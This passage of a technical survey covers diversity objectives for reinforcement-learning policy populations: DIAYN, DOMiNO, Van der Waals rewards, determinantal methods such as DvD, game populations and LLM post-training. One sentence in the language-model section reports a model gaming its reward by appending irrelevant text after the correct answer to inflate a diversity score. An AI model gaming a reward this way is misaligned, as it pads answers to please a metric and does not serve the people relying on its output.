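The classifier-based method mentioned earlier is DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues published in 2019. If $z$ is a policy's label, $p(z)$ its share of the runs and $p(z\mid s)$ the probability that the classifier gives it in state $s$, the reward is

$$r(s\mid z)=\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z).$$

No distance appears in this formula, but Bayes' rule turns $p(z\mid s)$ into an expression in the occupancies. As Zahavy and colleagues show in their paper on convex MDPs, the total that all the policies earn is then

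$$\sum_z p(z)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(d_z\,\Big\|\,\sum_k p(k)\,d_k\Big),$$

the average divergence of each policy's occupancy from the population's mean occupancy. Here the occupancies are over states. With two equally frequent policies, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their state occupancies. So DIAYN and Ghasemi and colleagues differ mainly in what they do with three or more policies, and in whether actions count.

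The paper on successor features states the convexity of this objective as a lemma. Hold the other policies fixed and let $x$ be the time that policy $z$ spends in one state. That state contributes

$$x\log\frac{p\,x}{p\,x+c}$$

to the policy's score, where $p=p(z)$ and $c>0$ is the other policies' weighted time there. The second derivative is $c^2/\big(x(px+c)^2\big)$, which is positive, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The curvature arises because $p(z\mid s)$ rises as the policy spends more time in $s$. It has nothing to do with the neural network that stands in for the exact classifier. Zahavy and colleagues add that the local maxima could all be nearly as good as the best, as researchers have found for the training of deep networks.

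Eysenbach and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of distinct policies under this objective, so copies are not limited to their three-state example. In the four-policy example, if the classifier receives the action as input, the objective is 1 bit for $(0,0,1,1)$ and 0.54 bits for even spacing. With copies, the action always narrows the choice to two policies, although it can't distinguish between those two. Even spacing leaves more uncertainty because the two middle policies each take both actions some of the time.

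The reward also stops growing once the classifier can identify every policy with certainty, even if the policies become more different. If each of ten policies always holds a knee at a slightly different angle, a good classifier can identify every one, and the objective is already at its maximum of $\log 10$.

### Correlation with earlier policies

*Diverse Successive Policies*, the algorithm in the successor-features paper, measures differences on a scale that the features provide. It trains one policy at a time. The first maximizes the task reward, and each later policy maximizes a diversity reward while staying near-optimal. Since the earlier policies no longer change, the "average" version of this reward is a fixed linear function of the features:

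$$r(s)=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\psi_j\cdot\phi(s).$$

The new policy's value under this reward is the negative of its average inner product with the $k$ earlier policies. Zahavy and colleagues call the inner product a correlation, although they don't subtract means or divide by standard deviations.

The omission matters because an inner product can be small either when two vectors point in different directions or when one of them is short. With the single feature $p$, the policy at $p=0$ has zero correlation with everything, including its own copies, so after a first policy at $p=\tfrac12$ every later policy would move to $p=0$. One-hot features do better at first, because if the first policy always chooses $a$, the second always chooses $b$. The average is then $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so both actions earn the third policy the same reward. If it happens to choose $a$, the fourth chooses $b$,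 and the result is two pairs of copies.

Zahavy and colleagues point out a related weakness. If two earlier policies have opposite successor features, as could happen with forward and backward velocities, they cancel in the average. Their "minimum" reward avoids this:

$$r(s)=\min_{j\le k}\big\{-\psi_j\cdot\phi(s)\big\}.$$

Suppose one policy moves forward with velocity 1 and another backward with velocity −1. The average reward is zero at every velocity $x$, while the minimum reward is $-|x|$, which favours a third policy that stands still. Taking the minimum in each state is a stricter standard than the policy's correlation with its closest predecessor, because the average of the per-state minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages. For example, a policy that rocks back and forth has an average velocity of zero, so it has no correlation with either of the others, but it is penalized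 whenever it moves. The per-state minimum does, however, make the reward a fixed function of the state, so any standard algorithm can maximize it.

Zahavy and colleagues rescale the rewards and pass them through an exponential function to keep them bounded. This also makes the rewards more sensitive to small differences when many policies are similar.

They compared both rewards with discrimination and with *robustness*, which seeks the population whose best member does as well as possible under the least favourable reward $w\cdot\phi$ with $\|w\|\le 1$:

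$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \min_{\|w\|\le1}\ \max_i\ \psi_i\cdot w .$$

A single policy is enough for this, although one would expect it to require variety. If policies may randomize, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that no population can do better than the single policy with the shortest $\psi$. In the two-action example with one-hot features, the least favourable reward for the pair "always $a$" and "always $b$" is about −0.71 for both actions, so each policy earns about −0.71. A single policy that chooses between the actions by coin flip earns the same. Varied populations can still appear in practice if training starts far from the policy with the shortest $\psi$.

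The comparison used simulated walkers and dogs, with eight policies per run and a million environment steps for each policy. On the standing task, the minimum reward produced the most varied walkers, followed by the average reward. The robustness reward stopped producing new behaviour after three rounds. Discrimination produced some variety but less than the two correlation rewards. Zahavy and colleagues believe this is because policies that only maximize the task reward are already easy to tell apart. On walking, both correlation rewards did better than robustness and discrimination. A dog trained with the minimum reward learned several ways to stand on three legs, whereas without a diversity reward it always stood on four.

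This evidence is suggestive but thin, because Zahavy and colleagues judged diversity by watching videos, citing the lack of an agreed metric in the field, and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The ranking still fits the theory, since a reward that only requires policies to be distinguishable can increase little once they differ in small ways.

### Distance to the nearest policy

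DOMiNO trains all the policies at once and looks only at each policy's closest neighbour. Its first objective is

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\neq i}\|\psi_i-\psi_j\|^2 ,$$

and with $j_i^*$ for the policy nearest to $i$, the reward is

$$r_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_{j_i^*}).$$

If policy $i$ lifts its left knee higher on average than its nearest neighbour, it earns reward whenever its left knee is high. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng derived the same expression with the opposite sign to make a policy imitate an expert.

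Zahavy and colleagues name the distance in this objective after Hausdorff, but their formula gives the smallest gap between two sets. The standard Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. The sets $\{0\}$ and $\{0,1\}$ have a gap of 0 and a Hausdorff distance of 1. The standard definition would suit this objective poorly because the distance between one policy and the set of all the others would be its distance to the furthest of them. A policy with an exact copy in the set could then still score high, whereas it scores zero under the smallest gap.

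This does not rule out copies, because $D$ adds up the squared distances of all the policies. For $(0,0,1,1)$, every policy has a copy and $D=0$. For even spacing, each of the four distances is $\tfrac13$ and $D=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac49\approx0.22$. For $(0,0,0,1)$, three policies contribute nothing but the fourth is a full unit from its neighbour, so $D=0.5$, the highest value that four policies on the line can reach. This happens because, after squaring, one distance of 1 counts for more than four distances of $\tfrac13$. With plain distances, the total would be 1.33 for even spacing and 1 for $(0,0,0,1)$. With logarithms, as in the novelty score mentioned earlier, any copy would make the total minus infinity.

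DOMiNO nevertheless found ten visibly different ways of standing. A likely part of the explanation is that its reward is not the gradient of $D$. Moving policy $i$ changes its own distance to its nearest neighbour, but it also changes the distance of every policy $k$ whose nearest neighbour is $i$. The full gradient is

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\Big[(\psi_i-\psi_{j_i^*})+\sum_{k:\,j_k^*=i}(\psi_i-\psi_k)\Big].$$

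The paper defines the reward as the gradient of the whole objective, but its formula and published code contain only the first term. Omitting the rest changes the outcome when there are three or more policies. With two, it only halves the reward, because each policy is the other's nearest neighbour and both terms are the same.

In the $(0,0,0,1)$ example, if one of the three copies moves a small distance $x$ to the right, its own squared distance rises from 0 to $x^2$, while that of the policy at 1 falls from 1 to $(1-x)^2$. The decrease is much larger than the increase, so the full gradient pushes the policy back to 0. DOMiNO's reward leaves out the decrease, so it drives the copies apart once they differ at all.

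The omission turns the problem into a game in which each policy tries to increase only its own distance. Even spacing is an equilibrium. The policy at $\tfrac13$ would come closer to a neighbour by moving either way, and the largest distance it could get in any other gap is $\tfrac16$. The policies at the ends can't move further out, and moving inwards would bring them closer to a neighbour. No other arrangement of four policies on the line is stable, because the outermost policies always move to the ends and an inner policy moves away from its nearer neighbour until it is halfway between its two neighbours.

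Even spacing is also a local maximum of $D$, so the full gradient could lead there too from a suitable start. However, $(0,0,0,1)$ is stable under the full gradient and unstable under DOMiNO's reward, so leaving out the missing terms seems to help, at least on a line. An early version of the convex-MDP paper left out the corresponding terms for DIAYN. When Zahavy and colleagues restored them, they cancelled a leftover term from the policy's own part, and the full gradient became the usual DIAYN reward, up to the factor $p(z)$. The corresponding terms do not cancel for DOMiNO's objective.

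The argument for even spacing assumes that each update is small. If the second policy drifts to $p=0.34$, it is slightly nearer to $\tfrac23$ than to 0, so the reward favours action $b$. The policy that maximizes this reward has $p=0$, which is an exact copy of the first. An algorithm that fully maximized the reward in each round would therefore move the second policy to 0. One that updates the policies slightly and then recomputes the rewards will only move it back towards $\tfrac13$.

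Exact copies still get no diversity reward. DOMiNO starts with the same estimate of $\psi$ for every policy, so it must rely on differences in the first samples to start separating the policies.

Zahavy and colleagues report diversity on the scale of this objective, so a single outlier can produce a high score. For the ten-policy populations they illustrate, they also give the distances between all pairs, which are a better check of diversity.

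### Stopping at a chosen distance

DOMiNO's second objective replaces the square with a function that rises to a peak and then falls. Write $\ell_i=\|\psi_i-\psi_{j_i^*}\|$ for the distance from policy $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The objective and its reward are

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\tfrac12\ell_i^2-\tfrac15\frac{\ell_i^5}{\ell_0^3}\Big),\qquad r_i(s,a)=\Big(1-\Big(\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_0}\Big)^3\Big)\,\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_{j_i^*}).$$

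The Van der Waals force is named after the forces between atoms, which attract at long range and repel at short range. The designer chooses the distance $\ell_0$. At half that distance, the factor in front is 0.875, so the policy gets nearly the full push. At $\ell_0$ the factor is zero, so the policy pursues only the task reward. At twice $\ell_0$ it is −7, and the diversity reward pulls the policy back strongly.

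With $\ell_0=\tfrac13$, a policy contributes most when its nearest neighbour is exactly $\tfrac13$ away. Even spacing achieves this for all four policies at once, so it is the best possible population. The omitted gradient terms no longer matter there, because each of them is zero. The population $(0,0,0,1)$ now does very badly, as its outlier is three times too far away:

| Objective | $(0,0,1,1)$ | $(0,0,0,1)$ | Even spacing |
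|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, all pairs | 4 | 3 | 2.22 |
| Jensen-Shannon, all pairs | 4 | 3 | 2.38 |
| Discrimination by action, in bits | 1 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Half the squared distance to the nearest | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Van der Waals, $\ell_0=\tfrac13$ | 0 | −4.90 | 0.13 |
| Van der Waals, $\ell_0=1$ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The last row shows that the fix depends on the choice of $\ell_0$. Well below $\ell_0$, the function is almost the same as the square and has the same fault. It becomes concave only above about $0.63\,\ell_0$, where equal distances begin to score higher than unequal ones. If $\ell_0$ is much larger than the spacing that the population can reach, three copies and an outlier score highest again. If $\ell_0$ is too small, the objective reaches its maximum before the population is as diverse as it could be. With $\ell_0=0.2$, the populations $(0,0.2,0.4,0.6)$ and $(0,0.2,0.8,1)$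 both have the highest possible score, although the first leaves two fifths of the line empty.

In practice the designer doesn't know the right spacing in advance, but can try several values. On the standing walker with ten policies, Zahavy and colleagues tried different combinations of $\ell_0$ and the optimality ratio $\alpha$. Task reward depended mainly on $\alpha$ and diversity mainly on $\ell_0$, so the two could be adjusted almost independently.

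They also removed the near-optimality constraint and added the Van der Waals reward to the task reward. Populations trained with $\ell_0=0.25$ reached a diversity of about 0.25, whatever their size. For a given $\ell_0$, larger populations got less task reward, and at large values of $\ell_0$ only populations of ten reached the chosen distance without losing task reward. One would expect this if there is limited room among the good policies. Setting the repulsive power in the formula to 0, 1 or 2 and the attractive power to 3, 4 or 5 made some runs converge more slowly, but all reached about the same diversity and task reward.

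Distances also depend on the features, so $\ell_0$ has no meaning without them. If one feature is a joint's speed and we switch its unit from metres to centimetres per second, differences in that feature become a hundred times larger and can drown out all the others. Zahavy and colleagues tested a different choice of features by replacing the joint positions and velocities with the internal activations of the policy's own neural network. Over 20 training runs, the average diversity was:

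| Measured in | Trained on joint features | Trained on network features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint features | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Network features | 2.14 | 2.35 |

Each population is only modestly more diverse in the space in which it trained. Learned features could therefore be an option when no suitable features are already available, such as when the input is a camera image, though this test used a walker with joint measurements as input. The same population scores about twice as high in one space as in the other, so neither a diversity score nor a good value of $\ell_0$ carries over from one set of features to another.

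## Diversity measured by determinants

Most of the distance sums above can be high even when some policies are identical, as long as the others are far enough apart. The determinant of a matrix of similarities between all pairs of policies avoids this problem, because it is zero whenever two policies coincide, however far away the rest are. With a suitable measure of similarity, the evenly spaced population in the four-policy example therefore scores higher than both populations with copies.

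### The volume that a population spans

Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of policies $i$ and $j$. The simplest similarity is the inner product $\psi_i\cdot\psi_j$. If the rows of a matrix $\Psi$ are the policies' successor features, then $K=\Psi\Psi^\top$. For two policies whose vectors meet at an angle $\theta$,

$$\det K=\|\psi_1\|^2\|\psi_2\|^2-(\psi_1\cdot\psi_2)^2=\|\psi_1\|^2\|\psi_2\|^2\sin^2\theta ,$$

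which is the squared area of the parallelogram with sides $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$. Three policies span a slanted box, and $\det K$ is its squared volume. In general, adding a policy multiplies the determinant by $h^2$, where $h$ is the height of the new vector above the space that the other vectors span.

A copy of another policy has height zero, so the determinant is zero. The same happens if a policy's successor features are any weighted sum of the others', as when a policy tosses a coin at the start and then runs one of two existing policies.

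The Gaussian kernel is another common similarity,

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\psi_i-\psi_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is 1 for identical policies and approaches 0 as they move apart. The designer chooses the width $\sigma$. For two policies with similarity $k$ the determinant is $1-k^2$. For three it is

$$1-k_{12}^2-k_{13}^2-k_{23}^2+2k_{12}k_{13}k_{23}.$$

If policies 1 and 2 have similarity 0.99, and policy 3 has similarity 0.1 to each of them, the determinant is about 0.02. Three policies that all have similarity 0.5 to one another have a determinant of 0.5, about 25 times as large. The sum of squared distances reverses this ranking, giving 9.2 for the first population and 4.2 for the second when $\sigma=1$.

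The idea comes from *determinantal point processes*, which physicists first used to model fermions, particles that repel one another. Such a process picks a random subset from a fixed list of items. The probability of picking the subset $Y$ is $\det(K_Y)/\det(K+I)$, where $K_Y$ keeps only the rows and columns of $K for the items in $Y$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Two identical items never appear together. The methods below mostly use only the determinant. They change the policies themselves to make it larger, instead of drawing policies at random from a list.

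### The reward derived from the determinant

The logarithm of the determinant has the same best populations and a simpler gradient. A small change $dK$ changes $\log\det K$ by the trace of $K^{-1}dK$. If only $\psi_i$ moves, the changes are in row $i$ and column $i$ of $K=\Psi\Psi^\top$, and adding them up gives

$$\nabla_{\psi_i}\log\det K=2\sum_j (K^{-1})_{ij}\,\psi_j ,\qquad r_i(s,a)=2\,\phi(s,a)\cdot\sum_j (K^{-1})_{ij}\,\psi_j .$$

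The average reward policy $m$ would earn under policy $i$'s reward is $2\sum_j (K^{-1})_{ij}\,\psi_j\cdot\psi_m=2\sum_j(K^{-1})_{ij}K_{jm}$, which is 2 if $m=i$ and 0 otherwise. So each policy gets a reward on which all the others currently score zero.

In the two-action example with one-hot features, if $p_1=0.8$ and $p_2=0.3$, the first policy's reward is 2.8 for $a$ and $-1.2$ for $b$. Under this reward, the first policy earns 2, and the second would earn $0.3\times2.8-0.7\times1.2=0$. The first policy can earn more by choosing $a$ more often.

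Standard algorithms can train neural network policies with such a reward. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove this for a different objective in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the ordinary policy gradient under the reward equals the gradient of the population objective when the coefficients are held fixed during each update. Their proof applies the chain rule, so it also covers $\log\det K$. However, none of the experiments in this section use exactly the reward above.

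With the other policies fixed, $\det K$ is proportional to $h_i^2$, a convex function of $\psi_i$. Without a near-optimality constraint, the best choice for each policy is therefore again at a corner of the polytope.

### Where the inner product fails

If there are more policies than features, $\det\Psi\Psi^\top$ is zero for every population, because $n$ vectors can't span an $n$-dimensional volume in a space with fewer dimensions. The four policies on a line have one feature, so they always score zero. A Gaussian kernel removes this limit. It corresponds to an inner product between vectors with infinitely many features, so its matrix has a positive determinant for any number of distinct points, though the determinant can be tiny. For four evenly spaced policies it is about 0.00001 at $\sigma=1$, 0.18 at $\sigma=\tfrac13$ and almost 1 at $\sigma=0.1$, where the policies already count as completely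 different and moving them further apart barely increases it. So $\sigma$ has to be chosen as carefully as DOMiNO's $\ell_0$.

The inner product also depends on where we put zero. Suppose the features are speed and knee angle, and two gaits have $\psi=(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$. The vectors are parallel, so the determinant is 0. If we measure knee angle from a different zero, so that both gaits have angle 1, the determinant becomes 1, although neither gait has changed. A Gaussian kernel uses only the differences between feature vectors, so its determinant is the same in both cases.

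Near-duplicates are harder to fix. The reward vector for policy $i$ has length $2/h_i$, which goes to infinity as the policy approaches the span of the others. With $p_1=0.51$ and $p_2=0.50$, the first policy's reward is $+100$ for $a$ and $-100$ for $b$. This pushes the policies apart, which is what we want, but an error of 0.02 in the estimate of $p_1$ would reverse the signs. A Gaussian kernel doesn't help here. Its reward is

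$$r_i(s,a)=-\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j\ne i}(K^{-1})_{ij}K_{ij}\;\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j),$$

and for two policies a small distance $d$ apart the push is again about $2/d$.

One remedy is to use $\log\det(K+\eta I)$ with a small positive $\eta$, which keeps the value finite but makes exact copies possible again. Under a Gaussian kernel, the gradient then does not push two exact copies apart. With the inner product and more policies than features, the objective may not be higher for distinct policies than for copies. For example, with four unit vectors in a plane and $\eta=1$, the determinant is 9 both for two pairs of copies at right angles and for vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

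Pairwise repulsion also loses the protection against copies. The objective that Hedayatian and colleagues start from subtracts $\exp(-\|\psi_i-\psi_j\|^2/\ell^2)$ for each pair, weighted by how well both policies do on the task. If the policies are all equally good and not very similar, this is approximately $\log\det K$ for a Gaussian kernel of width $\ell$, because $\log\det K\approx-\sum_{i<j}K_{ij}^2$ when the similarities are small. The approximation fails when policies are close together relative to $\ell$. For four policies on the line with $\ell=1$, the penalty is 3.47 for two pairs of copies and 4.33 for even spacing, so the copies score better, even though their $\log\det K$ is minus infinity.

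### Diversity via Determinants

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained whole populations on a determinant. Their algorithm, *Diversity via Determinants* or DvD, describes a policy by its actions. In most of the experiments it took 20 random states from those seen in the previous iteration and listed the actions that each policy would take there. This list, the policy's *embedding*, replaces the successor features in a Gaussian kernel. The objective is

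$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E[R(\pi_i)]+\lambda\det K ,$$

where $R$ is the total task reward in a run. DvD uses the plain determinant, which always lies between 0 and 1. Near-duplicates therefore cause no explosion, but they also get only a weak push apart. The paper suggests $\log\det K$ for embeddings that depend on trajectories, but it gives the gradient with the wrong sign, which would pull the policies together. This shouldn't have affected the experiments, which relied on random perturbations or automatic differentiation.

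During training, a bandit algorithm uses Thompson sampling to choose $\lambda$ from two values, 0 and 0.5. It keeps a probability distribution over each value's chance of raising the task reward. At each step it draws a number from each distribution, uses the value with the larger draw, and updates that value's distribution according to whether the reward rose. The bandit therefore credits diversity only when the reward rises soon afterwards, which makes sense if diversity is meant to help exploration, but less so if the goal is a varied population.

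Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that the objective can find a population of distinct optimal policies. The theorem assumes a finite MDP with at least $n$ distinct optimal policies, where every other policy's reward is below the optimum by more than some gap $\Delta>0$. Replacing an optimal policy with a suboptimal one then lowers the reward term by more than $\Delta$ and raises the diversity term by at most $\lambda$. So if $0<\lambda<\Delta$, every policy in a population that maximizes the objective is optimal, and the policies must be distinct because copies would make the determinant zero.

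The gap is a strong condition. A randomized policy can lose arbitrarily little reward by choosing a worse action with a small enough probability, so unless every policy is optimal, a gap can exist only among deterministic policies. The designer would also need to know $\Delta$ to set $\lambda$, and the theorem doesn't cover a weight that switches between 0 and 0.5.

A small example in the paper shows the advantage of determinants over distances. Five policies earn the top reward, with embeddings at the four corners of a square, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and at its centre. A population of five optimal policies has a positive determinant only if it contains all five. But the sum of pairwise distances rises from 19.3 to 20.5 if we replace the central policy with a copy of a corner policy.

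The paper also says that for two or three policies close together, the determinant is approximately proportional to the sum of squared distances. This is true for two policies, but for three the squared-distance terms cancel, leaving approximately $4A^2/\sigma^4$, where $A$ is the area of the triangle formed by their embeddings. Three policies in a line therefore score much less than three in a triangle of similar size.

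### What the DvD experiments measured

Most experiments used evolution strategies, which perturb a network's parameters at random and move them towards the perturbations that scored well. The baselines were plain evolution strategies and NSR-ES, an earlier method that gives each policy a bonus for its average distance from the others and updates the policies one after another.

In the first test, a point had to go around a wall to reach a goal. Heading straight for the goal and hitting the wall gives a reward of about $-800$, while going around gives more than $-600$. With five policies, DvD got past the wall in all ten training runs, and both other methods failed. In another test, a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" could earn reward for running forwards or backwards. With three policies, DvD learned both directions for both bodies. Plain evolution strategies quickly learned to run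 the cheetah backwards but did badly forwards, and they learned nothing with the ant. On the cheetah, five policies did worse than three.

On four standard control tasks with less need for diversity, NSR-ES failed to train, while DvD did only slightly worse than plain evolution strategies overall and better on a two-legged walker. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.5 reduced performance but still gave good results. The choice of sampled states made little difference. A plain inner product did about as well as the Gaussian kernel, with median rewards of 1,945 and 1,926 on the walker. This is consistent with the problems above, because actions at 20 states give at least 20 features for only five policies.

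The last experiment combined DvD with TD3, a gradient-based algorithm, to make a simulated humanoid run. Standing still earns about 5,000, thanks to a bonus for not falling over. After a million steps, the median over seven training runs of the best policy's reward was:

| Method | Policies | Median best reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1 | 5,727 |
| TD3 without a diversity term | 5 | 5,654 |
| DvD with TD3 | 5 | 6,091 |

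Both differences from DvD are statistically significant at the 5% level. The second row is the useful control because it shows that having five policies didn't help by itself.

These results are stronger evidence for DvD as a whole than for the determinant itself. DvD differs from NSR-ES in its measure of diversity, but also in updating all policies jointly and adapting $\lambda$, and no experiment replaced the determinant with a sum of distances while keeping everything else the same. Apart from the test with two running directions, the experiments measured the best policy's reward, so they show that diversity helped the search but give little evidence of how varied the final populations were.

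### Actions instead of occupancies

An action embedding takes little compute because it doesn't require running the policy. It can also be differentiated directly through the network, whereas the gradient of an occupancy has to come from sampled experience. With a different kernel, the same approach can handle stochastic policies. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) uses a kernel based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between action distributions.

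But the embedding loses information about where actions lead and how often a policy reaches the states where it would take them. Two driving policies that steer one degree apart have almost the same embedding but end up in different places. Two policies that always take the same route, and so have identical occupancies, can count as different because they would act differently on a third policy's route, which neither ever takes. Under the theorem above, such a pair would count as distinct optimal policies.

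Actions with no consequences can also create false diversity. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) describes a team game in which one player stands idle and has no effect on the team's strategy, but action-based measures can give a high diversity score. The paper also points out that occupancy-based measures, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in general ignore the distance between states.

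### Populations for competitive games

In a game, one can also describe a policy by its results against each opponent. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) put these results into a payoff table $M$ and use $K=MM^\top$. They aim for a population that no opponent can exploit. This requires variety in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to some other.

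The determinant itself isn't used because it is zero when the population contains duplicates. It can also be zero when all the policies are different. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss, the payoff rows for rock, paper and scissors are $(0,-1,1)$, $(1,0,-1)$ and $(-1,1,0)$. These rows add up to zero, so their determinant is zero. In any symmetric zero-sum game, the determinant is zero for every odd-sized population whose policies play only each other.

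Perez Nieves and colleagues instead use the expected number of policies that a determinantal point process would pick from the population,

$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(I-(K+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. For rock, paper and scissors this is 1.5. The measure tolerates duplicates but doesn't quite ignore them. Adding a second rock raises it to 1.67, partly because the payoff table gains a column as well as a row.

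Their algorithm adds one policy at a time, chosen to do well against the opponent's current mixture of policies and to increase this measure. They tested it on payoff tables from 28 games, including one for 888 policies trained to play StarCraft. On the StarCraft table, it reached the lowest exploitability (the amount that players could gain by switching to their best responses) of the methods they compared, using fewer than 50 of the 888 policies. In these tests the tables were already complete, so the algorithm only had to choose mixtures of known policies, which is much easier than training new ones.

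Perez Nieves and colleagues also prove that each new policy enlarges the *gamescape*, the set of payoff vectors that mixtures of the policies can produce. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) proves, however, that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a population less exploitable. A policy can add a new pattern of wins and losses without helping against a strong opponent. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) repeats this objection and argues for measuring diversity in a representation that corresponds one-to-one and linearly to the policies. By that standard, payoffs against a limited set of opponents describe a policy poorly.

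### Several answers from one language model

Recent determinant objectives often score a set of answers from a single model. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to each prompt, turn them into vectors with a separate embedding model, and add the log-determinant of the answers' similarity matrix to the answers' total reward. *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to videos.

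As in *Polychromic Objectives*, the goal is one policy that behaves in many ways rather than a diverse population, so the method doesn't produce several policies to inspect, test or choose between. In the two-action example, two answers from one policy have a determinant of 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so the expected determinant is $2p(1-p)$. It is highest when the policy chooses both actions with equal probability and zero when the policy is deterministic. Two copies of the equal-probability policy would score zero as a population, even though that policy maximizes the expected determinant here.

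Chen and colleagues compared determinants with distances more cleanly than the DvD experiments did, because they changed only the measure of diversity. They trained a model to recommend a city to visit. In 100 samples, the model trained with average pairwise distance mostly recommended two cities, while the one trained with the determinant recommended the widest range of cities. They also found that determinants close to zero made training unstable, and added the identity matrix to prevent this.

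On a set of school mathematics problems, the method had almost the same single-answer accuracy as ordinary training (76.3% against 76.8%). The chance that at least one of ten answers was correct rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, though a method that rewards randomness in the choice of words reached 92.6%. Those runs used a reward model that judged whole answers. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, the model learned to give the correct answer first and then add irrelevant text to increase the diversity score.

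Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, apply $\log\det(K+\eta I)$ to several attempts by one agent at the same household task in a text-based simulation. Their training algorithm compares attempts within a group, so a bonus shared by the whole group would cancel out. They therefore credit each attempt with the determinant of the full matrix divided by the determinant without that attempt. Apart from the effect of $\eta$, this ratio is the squared height $h_i^2$ from above.

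The designer chooses what should vary. When the designer chose the mix of action types, the determinant-based score for that mix rose from 0.0019 to 0.0041 and the success rate stayed at 91.6%. When the designer chose the locations visited, the corresponding score rose from 0.0025 to 0.0079, but the success rate fell to 87.8%.

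## Keeping every policy near-optimal

None of these diversity measures depends on the task reward, so a population can score highly by failing at the task in different ways. Adding a weighted task reward, as Ghasemi and colleagues and DvD do, makes this less likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular policy does well. The constrained formulation requires every policy to reach a task value of at least $\alpha v^*$. Training enforces this by adjusting the weight on the task reward separately for each policy.

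### Adjusting the weights

The usual method gives each policy's constraint a *Lagrange multiplier* $\mu_i\ge 0$ and combines everything into one function, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L=D(d_1,\dots,d_n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i\,(r\cdot d_i-\alpha v^*).$$

Training maximizes $L$ over the policies and minimizes it over the multipliers. If policy $i$ falls short of the threshold, its bracket is negative, and raising $\mu_i$ lowers $L$ without limit. If the policy exceeds the threshold, $L$ is lowest at $\mu_i=0$, where its task term disappears and only diversity counts. Finding the policies that maximize the minimum of $L$ over the multipliers is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

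The gradient of $L$ with respect to $d_i$ is the diversity reward plus $\mu_i$ times the task reward, so a standard algorithm can train each policy on this sum. Meanwhile the multiplier follows the rule

$$\mu_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu_i-\eta\,(v_i-\alpha v^*)\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the policy's current task value and $\eta$ a step size. The weight on the task reward rises while the policy is below the threshold and falls while it is above.

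A very large multiplier would make the reward very large too, which can destabilize training. In both of their constrained algorithms, Zahavy and colleagues therefore use a bounded mix,

$$\sigma(u_i)\,r(s,a)+(1-\sigma(u_i))\,r_{d,i}(s,a),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $r_{d,i}$ is the diversity reward. The number $u_i$, which the papers also write as a multiplier, can be negative. The two weights always add up to one and their ratio is $e^{u_i}$, so $e^{u_i}$ plays the part of $\mu_i$.

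However, the sigmoid $\sigma$ is nearly flat at both ends. Each update of $u_i$ is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when the weights are equal but about 0.01 when the task reward has 99% of the weight. A walker that hasn't learned to stand breaks the constraint for many updates in a row, which pushes $\sigma$ towards 1. Once the walker can stand, $\sigma$ is slow to come back down. In Diverse Successive Policies, Zahavy and colleagues add an entropy term to the multiplier's objective to keep $\sigma$ away from both ends.

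### Estimating the best value

The threshold requires an estimate of $v^*$. Diverse Successive Policies and DOMiNO both get this estimate from the first policy, which they train on the task reward alone. DOMiNO trains that policy at the same time as the others, so the threshold changes during training. Zahavy and colleagues also tried using the highest value in the population, which worked about equally well.

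"Near-optimal" therefore means close in value to the first policy. If that policy reaches only 80% of the best possible value, $\alpha=0.9$ guarantees the others only 72%. The threshold applies only to the reward as written, so a policy can meet it and still do badly on anything the reward leaves out.

DOMiNO's estimates start at zero, so the threshold is low early in training, when the first policy is still bad at the task. The diversity reward can then gain weight before the other policies have learned much. Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, avoid this by training an expert beforehand. They also train the whole population on the task rewards alone for the first 800 of 2,000 iterations.

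Even an exact $v^*$ doesn't help if it is negative, because the threshold is then higher than any policy can reach. Positive values have a related problem. In an endless task, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is better, but it does change which policies qualify. On the original scale, the requirement becomes $v_i\ge\alpha v^*-(1-\alpha)c$. The two-action example with $r(a)=1$, $r(b)=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.9$ shows how much this matters:

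| Constant added | Rewards for $a$ and $b$ | Threshold | Policies that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
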